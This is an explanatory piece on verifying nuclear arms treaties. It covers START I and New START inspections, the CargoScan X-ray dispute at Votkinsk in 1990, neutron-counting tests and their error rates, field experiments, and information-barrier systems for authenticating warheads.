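The inspectors did not need to see the preparation because they controlled what went in and out. If the room held no re-entry vehicles beforehand, none were taken out during the work and none remained outside the front section at the end, every re-entry vehicle that had arrived on the missile was still on it. The inspectors also checked the covers because a large rigid cover might hide two re-entry vehicles or disguise the space between them.

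If the escort declared that an object under a cover was not a re-entry vehicle, the escort had to prove it. A radiation detector could not provide that proof, because START I's definition of a re-entry vehicle did not require a nuclear weapon inside.

START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more than that number. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. The hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the treaty's verification as less costly and complex overall than START I's, but inspectors have to do more to confirm an exact count than an upper limit.

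Suppose a missile carried six warheads but START I attributed ten to it, and its covers left inspectors unsure whether they saw six objects or seven. The missile would pass under START I either way, but under New START a seventh would make a declaration of six false. The new rule also revealed more, because the other side learned how a country had loaded individual missiles.

The covers caused disputes even under START I's easier rule. American officials complained that some Russian covers, and the way crews fitted them, made it hard to confirm that a missile carried no more than its attributed number. An owner can have an honest reason to use a bulky cover, because it hides the shape of a re-entry vehicle better than a close-fitting one. But a bulky cover also makes it harder to see where one object ends and the next begins, which would help an owner who wanted to cheat. Giving each object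 its own cover solves most of the problem, because inspectors can count the covers after checking that none is big enough for two objects.

### CargoScan at the Votkinsk factory gate

Inspectors at Votkinsk could not simply uncover and count the missiles they had to examine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors living beside the plant from July 1988. They worked 12-hour shifts around the clock, watching one road and one railway line. The plant had to give them at least 30 minutes' warning of any long vehicle and declare whether it carried a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20.

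The factory had assembled SS-20s and now made SS-25s. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* described the SS-25 as essentially a variation of the older SS-20. An SS-25 canister was large enough to hold an SS-20. Neutron counters could distinguish the two missiles at a missile base but not at the factory, because missiles left the factory without their nuclear warheads.

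The treaty let the Soviet Union keep making a missile with one stage that resembled a stage of the SS-20, as long as the two stages were not interchangeable and no other stage was similar. The first stages of the SS-25 and the SS-20 looked alike, so inspectors needed to know the length and diameter of the second stage. They could have up to eight canisters a year opened for this purpose. For the rest, the United States planned to use CargoScan, a machine that X-rayed a railcar as it rolled slowly past.

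An X-ray of the whole missile would have shown far more than the size of one stage. The 1989 memorandum therefore limited the image in both directions:

- Along the missile, the image could cover the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the second stage, with margins of 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. At the agreed speed of 18 centimetres a second, the beam was on for about 19 seconds.
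- From top to bottom, the image could show only what lay more than 69.5 centimetres above or below the missile's centre line. This left a blank band 139 centimetres high through the middle of the rocket motor.

The Americans therefore got two narrow strips, one along the top of the stage and one along the bottom. The motor's casing curves inwards at each end, so its outline crossed the edges of the blank band at four points. The inspectors could work out the size of the stage from those points and the straight edges between them. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, which is fine enough to measure something three metres long but too coarse to show small parts.

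The Soviet side had its own ways to keep the Americans within these limits. Soviet staff marked on the railcar where the beam should go on and off, and could put up shielding to protect the rest of the missile. They also fixed small radiation detectors to the railcar's exterior, both within and beyond the permitted area, and both sides read them after each scan. If the beam had strayed, the Americans had to erase the image in front of Soviet witnesses and scan again. The Americans also had to tell their hosts before switching the machine on, even for a test.

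The memorandum also limited how long the Americans could hold up the factory when CargoScan broke down. If they could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave unscanned, unless the Soviet side or some outside event had caused the fault.

At Magna, the United States let Soviet inspectors look directly at the rocket stages leaving the plant and measure them. The two governments agreed not to install an X-ray machine for the time being. If the Soviet Union later chose to install imaging equipment there, the equipment's resolution could be no better than 10 millimetres.

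### The crisis of March 1990

CargoScan was the only part of the treaty's verification that was behind schedule, according to Lifflander (2015) in the *Moscow Times*. In June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect, the Soviet side still had to finish the buildings and approve the technical documents, and the United States had to deliver the equipment. The machine was in place by February 1990, and the Americans declared it operational. Late that month, Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures, the rules for operating it jointly and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The official American history, on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes what happened next.

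On 1 March the plant announced that a railcar carrying a missile was leaving. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, had his inspectors measure it by hand and then asked to scan it. Soviet officials refused because they did not accept that CargoScan was ready. The two sides agreed to move the railcar into a heated building inside the American compound, where the inspectors watched it constantly while the two governments discussed the problem.

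It stayed there until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced that they were taking it out at once and that more railcars would leave unscanned. Peterson protested that this denied the United States its treaty rights and had the railcar photographed. At his request, the Soviet side also opened the missile's canister. Two more railcars carrying missiles left later that day. The inspectors examined them by hand but could not X-ray them. The Los Angeles Times dated all three departures to Saturday, 10 March.

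The next week, Secretary of State James Baker protested in a letter to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times reported that this was probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. A week earlier, news had emerged that East Germany held 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, another type of missile the treaty banned. The Bush administration worried that conservative critics would use the two episodes against the arms treaties it hoped to sign that year.

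Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days reviewing CargoScan and its procedures. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the machine within the terms of the memorandum. The inspectors were scanning railcars by the end of March.

The Soviet fear of revealing too much was reasonable, given how carefully the memorandum had limited the image. It also gave Moscow a convenient reason for delay, and the Americans at the gate could not tell which motive mattered more. They knew what the first canister held because they had used their treaty right to have it opened, but they could not tell from outside whether the two canisters that left unscanned held SS-25s. If either held an SS-20 that later turned up at an SS-25 base, inspectors with neutron counters could still detect it.

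American monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START I. The US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* gave monitors the right to confirm which missiles left a factory and that no undeclared ones did. On 21 October 2009, weeks before START I expired, the United States and Russia signed an agreement on closing the operation, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009). New START did not revive it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that inspectors still tracked mobile missiles by their identifiers and examined them at their bases. They also had only 35 Russian facilities to cover, down from around 70 under START I. But they could no longer independently count every new missile as it left the factory.

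### What an X-ray can distinguish

CargoScan worked because inspectors only needed to check the size of one missile stage. X-rays can also show whether a container is empty or how many separate dense objects it holds, but they are much less reliable for identifying an unknown object, especially behind thick metal.

An X-ray image records how much of the beam gets through at each point. Each extra layer of the same material cuts the beam by roughly the same proportion. If T is the thickness that reduces the beam to a tenth, the fraction that gets through a thickness x is

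10^(−x/T)

At the X-ray energies that cargo scanners use, T, the thickness that reduces the beam to a tenth of its intensity, is roughly 10 centimetres for steel. A steel wall 32 centimetres thick therefore lets through about 1/1,600 of the beam. A little under 20 centimetres of lead has the same effect.

That is about the limit of a large scanner today. In May 2026, www1.ru's *Rostec commissioned a container inspection complex* (2026) reported that the Russian state company Rostec had opened a scanner near Moscow that could see through up to 320 millimetres of steel. The figure comes from the manufacturer, and such figures usually give the thickness behind which an operator can still make out a test object, not fine detail. An older Russian machine could penetrate nearly as much. Malyshev, Bolshakov and colleagues report in *The IDK-6/9MeV Linear Electron Accelerator and its Application*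 that theirs penetrated more than 300 millimetres of steel with a beam of 6 million electronvolts, a measure of X-ray energy. CargoScan's beam already reached 9 million electronvolts.

Scanning speed has improved more. CargoScan imaged railcars moving at about 0.65 kilometres an hour, while a 2023 procurement specification, *X RAY TRAIN INSPECTION SCANNING SYSTEM*, requires clear images of trains moving at 1 to 10 kilometres an hour.

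Thicker shielding appears on the scan as a dark patch. The operator can see that something dense is there and trace its outline, but cannot tell what it is or what lies behind it. A customs officer who finds an unexplained dark patch can have the container opened. Treaty inspectors can do the same only if the treaty obliges the owner to open it. Without that obligation, a cheat can make the image useless by adding enough lead. Even with it, dark patches will cause many false alarms if the site has lawful reasons to store heavy machinery or thick metal.

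Newer scanners also estimate what an object is made of. They send X-rays through it at two energies and compare how much of each gets through, which depends partly on the material's atomic number (the number of protons in each atom). Malyshev and colleagues used beams of 6 and 9 million electronvolts to separate organic cargo from inorganic. Rosoboronexport, a Russian arms exporter, claims on its *ST-2630M* product page that this mobile scanner can estimate the weight of individual parts of a cargo and the atomic number of material hidden behind another object. A seller's claim is weak evidence of how well this would work against someone trying to defeat it. The basic measurement combines everything in the beam's path, so a light material and a heavy one in the right proportions can resemble a material with an atomic number in between.

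Even a perfect estimate of atomic number would not identify a nuclear weapon. Uranium enriched for a bomb has the same atomic number as the depleted uranium in shielding and ballast, because their atoms differ only in their number of neutrons. Plutonium's atomic number is 94 and uranium's is 92, too close for a cargo scanner to distinguish reliably. A sharper image would not solve this, and it would reveal more of the warhead's design.

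## Counting neutrons from outside the container

A cargo scanner cannot reliably tell plutonium from uranium, but a neutron counter often can, because plutonium emits neutrons continuously and uranium emits very few. Neutrons have no electric charge, so the electrons in a metal wall don't slow them down, and they interact only when they hit an atomic nucleus. Many therefore pass through a missile canister, and a counter a metre or two away can detect them. The counter produces a number rather than an image, so it reveals much less about a warhead's design than an X-ray would.

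### Why plutonium is easier to detect than uranium

Weapon-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, but about 6 per cent of it is plutonium-240, a form with one more neutron in each nucleus. Some plutonium-240 nuclei split on their own and release neutrons. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990), in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, calculated that a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium emits 56,000 neutrons a second, almost all of them from plutonium-240. Uranium nuclei split on their own far less often, so a kilogram of uranium enriched for weapons emits only 1.6 neutrons a second.

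They then estimated how many neutrons would leave a complete warhead, using simplified models because real designs are secret. In a plutonium core, each spontaneous split causes about one more, so a model with 4 kg of plutonium emitted 400,000 neutrons a second. A model with 12 kg of enriched uranium emitted 1,400 a second if its tamper, a heavy layer around the core, was made of depleted uranium, and 30 if the tamper was tungsten. They designed the tungsten version as a worst case. They doubted that either superpower had a warhead so hard to detect, but thought somebody could probably build one.

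A counter also registers neutrons produced by cosmic rays, which are more common at high altitude and near the poles. Under average conditions at sea level, the signal from the plutonium model equals this background at a distance of 25 metres. The signal from the uranium and tungsten model is below the background even at the warhead's surface.

### The INF Treaty's 50 per cent rule

Neutron counting was the only part of INF verification that dealt with a missile's nuclear components, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory.

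Inspectors needed to know the neutron readings for each missile to tell the permitted SS-25, which carried one warhead, from the banned SS-20, which carried three. In the summer of 1989, a special American team visited an SS-20 base and an SS-25 base in the Soviet Union and measured the neutrons coming through the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the data on site. These measurements became the benchmark for later inspections, under procedures that the two governments agreed on that December.

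At a converted base, inspectors set up the counter outside each canister while their hosts watched, and both sides recorded and plotted the results. A canister passed if its results were within 50 per cent of the benchmark; otherwise, the owner had to open it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

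The 50 per cent margin was wide enough to allow for small differences in the counter's position or the background radiation. If each of an SS-20's warheads emitted about as many neutrons as an SS-25's, the total would be about three times the benchmark, well outside the margin. The container was also opened if the reading was far below the benchmark, so an owner could not pass the test by blocking all the neutrons.

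But an owner might have removed two of an SS-20's three warheads, or added just enough shielding to make three look like one. The random opening guarded against both tricks because inspectors could see the missile itself. It required an honest owner to show only one missile per visit. If one of a base's nine canisters held a disguised SS-20, a single random opening would have had a one in nine chance of finding it. Over six visits the chance would have risen to about one in two, provided the missile stayed at the base. If all nine held SS-20s, the first opening would have exposed the violation.

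### START I's test, step by step

Under START I, inspectors used neutron counters to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear contained no nuclear material. They had no benchmark warhead for comparison, so they compared each object's neutron count with the background count at the site. Because neutrons arrive at random, even an empty container will sometimes give a count above background, so the rules had to specify how far above background a count had to be to be suspicious.

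Annex 15 of the treaty's inspection protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*, set out the test for cruise missiles and their containers:

1. The inspectors checked the counter with a calibration source, a small object emitting about 3,000 neutrons a second. If they had no working counter, the inspection went ahead without radiation measurements.
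2. The escort took two background readings at least ten metres from the object. Their average was B.
3. If B was above 450 counts, the escort had to choose another place and measure again.
4. The two sides calculated a comparison number, B + 4√B, and rounded it up.
5. The inspectors chose up to four points along the container. The escort put the counter where they asked, between 7 centimetres and 2 metres from the surface, and took two readings at each point.
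6. If the average at every point was no higher than the comparison number, the inspection of that container was over. If any average was higher, the inspectors recorded it and the container needed further inspection.

American counters took 150 seconds for each reading, and Soviet counters took either 150 or 1,000 seconds. Two background readings and eight at the container therefore took at least 25 minutes, or nearly three hours with the longer setting.

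Suppose the two background readings average 100 counts. The square root of 100 is 10, so the comparison number is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. A container passes if it averages 138 counts but not if it averages 143.

### How often the test is wrong

The annex contains no error rates, but anyone can work them out from ordinary counting statistics. Random counts that average 100 have a standard deviation, or typical scatter, of √100 = 10. Averaging two readings reduces this to 10/√2, or about 7.1. The inspectors compare two such averages, one for the background and one for the container. If the container is empty, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

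√(7.1² + 7.1²) = 10

For any background B, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of √B for the difference between the two averages, so the margin of 4√B is four standard deviations.

With a fixed margin of that size, an empty container would fail at a given point about once in 30,000 tests. The real rate is higher, because a background reading that happens to be low also lowers the comparison number. For B = 100, it is between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000. Even with four points, fewer than one empty container in 1,000 should fail.

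A source that adds 40 counts will fail the test only about half the time, because random scatter will often bring the average below 140. For inspectors to catch it 95 per cent of the time, its average has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the comparison number. The extra neutrons add some scatter of their own, so the number of added counts, s, has to satisfy

s − 40 = 1.645 × √(100 + s/2)

The solution is about 59. The table compares this with what Fetter and colleagues' model warheads would add, assuming an average sea-level background, a reading of B = 100 and no shielding. Distances are from the warhead's centre.

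| Model warhead | Neutrons emitted per second | Counts added at 1 m | Counts added at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg plutonium | 400,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| 12 kg enriched uranium, depleted uranium tamper | 1,400 | 220 | 56 |
| 12 kg enriched uranium, tungsten tamper | 30 | 5 | 1 |

Any inspector with a working neutron counter would detect the unshielded plutonium. The inspector could also detect the first uranium warhead at close range, but would almost always miss the second.

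The limit of 450 counts matters because the escort chose where to take the background readings, and could raise the comparison number by secretly putting a neutron source near that spot. The limit kept that number from exceeding 535. If the background at the container was really 100, a plutonium warhead would still fail by a huge margin, but the first uranium warhead would pass, because it would bring the count at one metre to only about 320.

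Inspectors could also use the counter on an object in a missile's front section that the escort declared non-nuclear. They chose one point for the measurement, and the annex treated an object that passed as "in fact, a non-nuclear object". This was a legal convention as much as a physical finding, because a warhead containing only uranium could pass. New START kept this use of the counters.

### Cruise missile containers

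START I put bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles in a separate category. Inspectors visiting bases for other bombers therefore had to check that the weapons storage areas held no such missiles.

At each base, inspectors could choose up to three containers large enough to hold the smallest missile of this kind. They measured each container and then used the neutron counter on its exterior. The usual opening and unloading followed only if they found radiation. The escort could unload the container out of sight, but had to do so in a way that left the inspectors confident that the contents had not been switched. If doubts remained, the inspectors recorded their findings and could ask for a photograph.

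If the counter gave no reading above the comparison number, the container stayed closed. This suited an honest owner, who would rarely have to open a container because of a false alarm. But if a storage area held 50 large enough containers and ten of them hid nuclear missiles, inspectors who chose three had only about an even chance of picking at least one of the ten.

The treaty had a stricter procedure for types of container that the owner had exhibited as holding long-range non-nuclear cruise missiles. Inspectors could choose at most three of these containers in any three-year period, but the escort had to open each one at the start. If looking inside did not settle the matter, the escort removed the missile, and the inspectors could use the counter on the missile itself.

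The two sides could then test whether the empty container was blocking neutrons. The escort put the calibration source inside, closed the container and took readings from outside at up to four points. The escort then took readings with the source in the open, at the same distance from the counter. After subtracting the background, the two sides divided the count through the container by the count in the open. If the source added 400 counts in the open but only 180 through the container wall, the ratio was 0.45. Inspectors recorded any ratio below 0.5 in their report, but a low ratio did not by itself prove a violation.

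To hide the plutonium warhead in the table from the counter at two metres, shielding would have to stop more than 99.7 per cent of the warhead's neutrons, and the test would easily detect a wall that did so. A wall that only halved the count would leave the warhead detectable.

But the test was required only for missiles and containers shown at official exhibitions, and for containers of the exhibited non-nuclear types at later inspections. It did not apply to the three containers inspectors could choose on an ordinary visit to a storage area. An owner who put a well-shielded nuclear missile in one of those could keep it closed, because inspectors were allowed to look inside only if the counter first detected radiation.

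### The Black Sea experiment

In July 1989, Soviet and American scientists tested several detectors on a real warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The two governments were arguing about nuclear cruise missiles on ships, and critics of a ban said it would be hard to verify. Thomas Cochran led the American team for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. In *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), he recalls that a senior Soviet geochemist had claimed detectors could find warheads from kilometres away, and that other Soviet scientists wanted to disprove the claim.

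The Soviet Navy left one nuclear-armed missile in one of the ship's 16 launch tubes. Two helicopters carrying large neutron counters flew past, one about 30 metres from the ship and the other nearly 80. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) divided the ship's length into ten zones and set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations above the expected background. START I used four.

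Both helicopters detected the warhead in the correct zone with less than ten seconds of counting. The nearer one recorded 6.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. The other recorded 2.9 against a threshold of 2.7, close to its detection limit. The nearer helicopter also recorded 2.33 in a zone with no warhead, just above the threshold of 2.32, and the scientists marked that reading "maybe".

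The helicopters had been used for spying before they were used for arms control. Belyaev and colleagues report that the same system detected nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, though they offer no independent confirmation.

The American team measured gamma rays, high-energy radiation whose exact energies reveal which isotopes are present. Their detector stood on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. Soviet officials allowed them ten minutes, but the team also collected data while setting up and calibrating the detector, for about 24 minutes in total. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) report in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that they identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and estimate that they could probably have done so from four metres away.

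They argued that such measurements did not reveal the warhead's design in any detail, but Russian weapons laboratories later disagreed. Cochran was told that American weapons scientists had compared the data with their library of designs and worked out the general type of warhead. A neutron count reveals less, and in this experiment it worked at a much greater distance.

Two of the seven experiments failed. A gamma-ray detector on a vessel beside the *Slava* picked up radioactivity in the ship's steel but not the warhead. Another detector had located the warhead from 12 metres in port, according to Soviet scientists, but found nothing from the shore once the ship was at sea. Even the successful experiments had an easy target, an unshielded missile in an exposed launcher above the deck. Scientists from both countries agreed afterwards that warheads behind shielding or near a ship's reactor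 would be extremely difficult to detect, if not impossible.

The experiment did not lead to a verified ban. In December 1989 Colin Powell, then America's most senior military officer, rejected a proposal to store such weapons ashore, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships anyway, without a treaty or joint inspections.

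### New counters for New START

Sandia National Laboratories designed the inspectors' first neutron counters in the late 1980s for the INF Treaty, and American inspectors were still using that generation decades later under New START. Eventually the maintenance team had to call retired suppliers to ask for spare parts.

Sandia's replacement did the same job with modern components. A full set weighed 54 kg instead of 91 and fit in three wheeled cases instead of four. Engineers ran about 1,000 tests on the equipment. In one, inspectors rolled a detector in its case down a steep hill and confirmed it still gave accurate readings. Russian specialists examined the new equipment for 30 days before Russia accepted it, and American inspectors then used it there.

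The replacement made the measurements more reliable and easier to carry out, but inspectors still counted neutrons, so a uranium-only warhead was no easier to find.

### A false alarm at Menzingen

On 8 March 2023, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and its partners staged a practice inspection at a former air defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland. The imaginary treaty required states to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near the aircraft or missiles that would carry them. The inspectors therefore had to confirm that there were no weapons in the bunkers, whereas New START inspectors usually took such measurements in the open air.

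Before the inspection, a Swiss laboratory prepared two bunkers for neutron measurements. One held a container with a californium source emitting at least 90,000 neutrons a second, and the other held an empty container. The inspectors did not know which was which. They largely followed the New START procedure, counting neutrons for 150 seconds at a time, according to *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023).

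The inspectors could not move the containers out of the bunkers, so they measured the background just outside. They counted 13 neutrons, which gave a comparison number of 28. At the container with the californium source they counted 4,485 and correctly reported an anomaly. At the empty container they counted 45, which was also above 28, so they mistakenly reported an anomaly there too.

Chance was a poor explanation for that second result, because 45 was far too high for ordinary scatter around 13. This was true even with the worksheets' higher rate of false alarms. They used one background reading and one container reading instead of the two of each used in START I, which reduces the margin from four standard deviations to about 2.8. After the laboratory removed the sources, the inspectors measured the bunker again and got the equivalent of only 1.5 counts. Neutrons had almost certainly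 been leaking in from the bunker next door.

If the inspectors could have removed the container and measured the background inside the bunker, they would have included the leak in their comparison. Instead, they reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons. At a real site, a lawful neutron source in a neighbouring building could lead to the same accusation.

The experiment also tested gamma-ray measurements, which can detect uranium. In one bunker the inspectors correctly flagged a container of depleted uranium projectiles, which gave 1,744 counts against a limit of 52. In another they correctly cleared an empty container, but it gave 130 counts above background in the energy range used to look for plutonium, close to the 146 that would have triggered an anomaly. The inspectors had turned the detector towards a wall to measure the background and towards the doors to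 measure the container, which may explain the extra counts.

The team concluded that neutron counting was enough for plutonium, that gamma rays were most useful for uranium, and that future inspectors would need both. It also warned that a dishonest host could hide a radiation source nearby while inspectors measured the background, so that a real weapon would pass. Letting the inspectors choose where to take that measurement would make this deception harder.

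### Adding neutrons from outside

Passive counting detects only the neutrons that an object emits by itself, so it can miss a weapon made with uranium alone or one behind enough shielding. A state could also try to make plutonium with much less plutonium-240, though purifying it would be expensive. Neutron counting also can't confirm that an object is a warhead, because other objects emit plenty of neutrons too, such as the californium source at Menzingen or a lump of plutonium in a box.

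Inspectors can look for uranium by sending neutrons into the container. A neutron that hits a uranium-235 or plutonium-239 nucleus can split it and release new neutrons. Some of these emerge after a delay, so a detector can count them once the outside source is off. Fetter and colleagues estimated that this method could detect the core of any unshielded warhead, including the uranium and tungsten design that passive counting misses, from about ten metres away.

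Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) describes using the same method to find a warhead in a satellite, and concludes that an object that responds with a strong burst of neutrons is a nuclear device. That goes too far, because reactor fuel can respond the same way. The response shows that the object contains material whose nuclei split easily, but inspectors need other evidence to show that it is a weapon.

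The method also requires more from the owner than passive counting does, because the equipment is more complicated, the neutrons can endanger people nearby and may damage the object, and the response can reveal sensitive information. Researchers are still trying to solve the secrecy problem, in papers including *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026).

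Thick neutron shielding remains a problem because it blocks both the neutrons a warhead emits and those that inspectors send into the container. But an X-ray can reveal the shielding, and the owner then has to explain why a container that supposedly holds nothing nuclear needs so much of it.

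## Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

A neutron counter can show that a container holds plutonium, but not that the plutonium is part of a warhead. US-Russian treaties seldom had to settle that question. As Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, the treaties limited deployed warheads, which sit on missiles and bombers that are easy to count. If a treaty covered warheads in storage, or required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to check the objects themselves.

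The best evidence would come from a gamma-ray spectrum, which identifies isotopes, and a neutron radiograph, which shows how the parts fit together. But these measurements would also expose the design, and the owner may not be free to share them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear-weapon states from helping anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, so *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes protecting these data from international inspectors as a legal obligation as well as a national interest.

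### Attributes and templates

Inspectors could test for attributes, which are properties that an object must have to count as a warhead. The two sides agree in advance on which attributes to test, such as the presence of plutonium and a minimum mass, and an instrument displays yes or no for each. This method doesn't require a real warhead for comparison.

The alternative is to measure a reference warhead that both sides accept as real and store the result as a template. Inspectors compare the measurement of each later object with this template. The sides have to agree in advance which warhead to use as the reference and how closely the others must match it, since no two warheads are exactly alike.

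Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, argue that attribute checks are easier to fool. Once the sides have set the thresholds, the owner knows which fakes will pass. If the minimum is 2 kg of plutonium and the owner's warheads hold 4 kg, the owner can remove almost half the plutonium from each warhead and still pass.

*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* divides fakes into two kinds. A compositional hoax contains the wrong material or isotopes, while a geometrical hoax contains the right materials in the wrong arrangement. Attribute tests catch some compositional hoaxes but usually miss geometrical ones. The table's example uses an attribute test for at least 2 kg of weapon-grade plutonium and a template from a warhead that holds 4 kg.

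| Object offered to inspectors | Attribute test | Template test |
|---|---|---|
| Real warhead of the reference type | Accepts | Accepts |
| Real plutonium warhead of another type | Accepts | Rejects |
| Reference type with 1 kg of plutonium missing | Accepts | Rejects, if the measurement is sensitive enough |
| Plain 3 kg lump of weapon-grade plutonium | Accepts | Rejects |
| Real warhead containing only uranium | Rejects | Rejects, unless inspectors have a template for that type |
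| Lead dummy, where the reference was also a lead dummy | Rejects | Accepts |

Even a simple attribute can be hard to measure when inspectors don't know what surrounds the plutonium. A small bare piece and a larger shielded one can produce similar readings. In *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) therefore judge each technique partly by how well it characterises an object when inspectors know only some of its layout.

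### From detector to red or green light

Russia, the United States and the IAEA developed an attribute test under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted a way for the two countries to put plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring, including some still in the form of intact warhead components. Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's office for the project, wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that converting those components to unclassified shapes first could have taken decades.

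The experts considered every measurement method they could think of and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on an information barrier, a combination of hardware and procedure that takes the secret measurement and releases only a yes or no. Their design, known by the initials AVNG, asked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapon-grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how it was meant to work:

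1. An operator puts the sealed container in a shielded chamber and closes the door. The only controls are simple switches.
2. A germanium detector records the gamma rays, whose energies identify plutonium and the proportions of its isotopes. At the same time, a second instrument counts neutrons and records how often several arrive almost together.
3. A computer works out the mass from both sets of data. It has no hard drive, nobody can rewrite its software, and it holds the secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off.
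4. The computer compares each result with its threshold.
5. A one-way link carries the answers, and nothing else, to a panel with a red or green light for each question.

The computer needs both the neutron and gamma-ray measurements because the neutrons come mainly from plutonium-240, which is a minor part of the plutonium. Suppose the neutron measurement indicates 231 grams of plutonium-240. The container holds 3.5 kg of plutonium if the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6.6 per cent of the total, but only 1.3 kg if it makes up 17.2 per cent.

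A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", cuts the power if anyone opens the system during a secret measurement. Shielding blocks radio signals in both directions, so inspectors cannot pick up the data from outside and the owner cannot send in a false answer.

In "open" mode, inspectors can test the system on unclassified plutonium and see all the data. In "secure" mode, they see only the lights. The security circuits share no data with the measuring equipment, so that equipment should work the same way in both modes. That gives inspectors some reason to trust a green light in secure mode, provided nobody has altered the electronics.

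### What the Trilateral Initiative tested

American laboratories built two prototypes. They demonstrated the first in June 1999 and the second, which measured six attributes, the following summer. At the second demonstration, Russian visitors chose a plutonium oxide sample to be measured again to check that the results were consistent, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*.

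Both prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers could see no diagnostic information, so they spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way link to assure inspectors that the host was not using the display to tamper with the system.

Russia built the AVNG at Sarov, one of its nuclear weapons laboratories, and demonstrated it over three days in June 2009. In *AVNG System Demonstration*, Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe how the American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed the tests by telephone and watched the video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, the observers gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and later looked for it on the screen.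 They also telephoned with requests such as "smile and wave at the camera".

The mass threshold was 2 kg, and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1. A 3.5 kg source with a ratio of 0.07 produced three green lights. Two 1 kg sources were below the mass threshold, and one of them also had too high a ratio, at 0.25. The system showed the correct pattern of lights for both, and for an "imitator" that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It also shut down correctly when staff opened a door, pressed the emergency stop or switched off the power.

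These were fairly easy cases, well away from the thresholds. The laboratory also had a 2 kg source with a ratio of 0.10, exactly at both limits, but Kondratov and colleagues report no measurement of it. The demonstration included only one secure-mode measurement of plutonium, for which staff filled in grooves on the canister that the system used to recognise unclassified contents.

The IAEA never used the system. In 2002 the American and Russian governments declared the Initiative's work complete, without signing a verification agreement or submitting any material under it. Mayhew attributes this mainly to fading political support. Neither government was still committed to using the technical framework by the time it was ready.

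The experts had also left several problems unsolved. They had a method for plutonium but none for uranium. They had not agreed on when plutonium would be so hard to recover that monitoring could end. An unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year, but nobody had agreed on an official figure or who would pay. Shea thought the IAEA's hardest task was to make sure that equipment the host built and held was genuine. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, the host would examine it by secret methods and might never give it back. The three parties planned to design, build and test the equipment together, but the Initiative ended before they could do so.

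The system also would not have confirmed that an object was a warhead. Shea lists that as a further step, which the Initiative did not attempt. A lump of weapon-grade plutonium of the right mass would have passed. That was acceptable when the aim was to take plutonium out of military use, but a treaty that gave a state credit for each warhead it dismantled would need a test that such a lump would fail.

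### Britain and Norway

The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project on dismantling warheads in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons and may not receive design information about them, so the project could not use any. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state taking apart a bomb, and a British team played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

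The two countries also designed and built an information barrier together, so both knew how it should work. It used a germanium detector and a pass or fail display. The inspectors still had to establish that nobody had altered a particular unit while the host had it. They also could not prove from the measurement alone that the object at the start of the process was a real weapon.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

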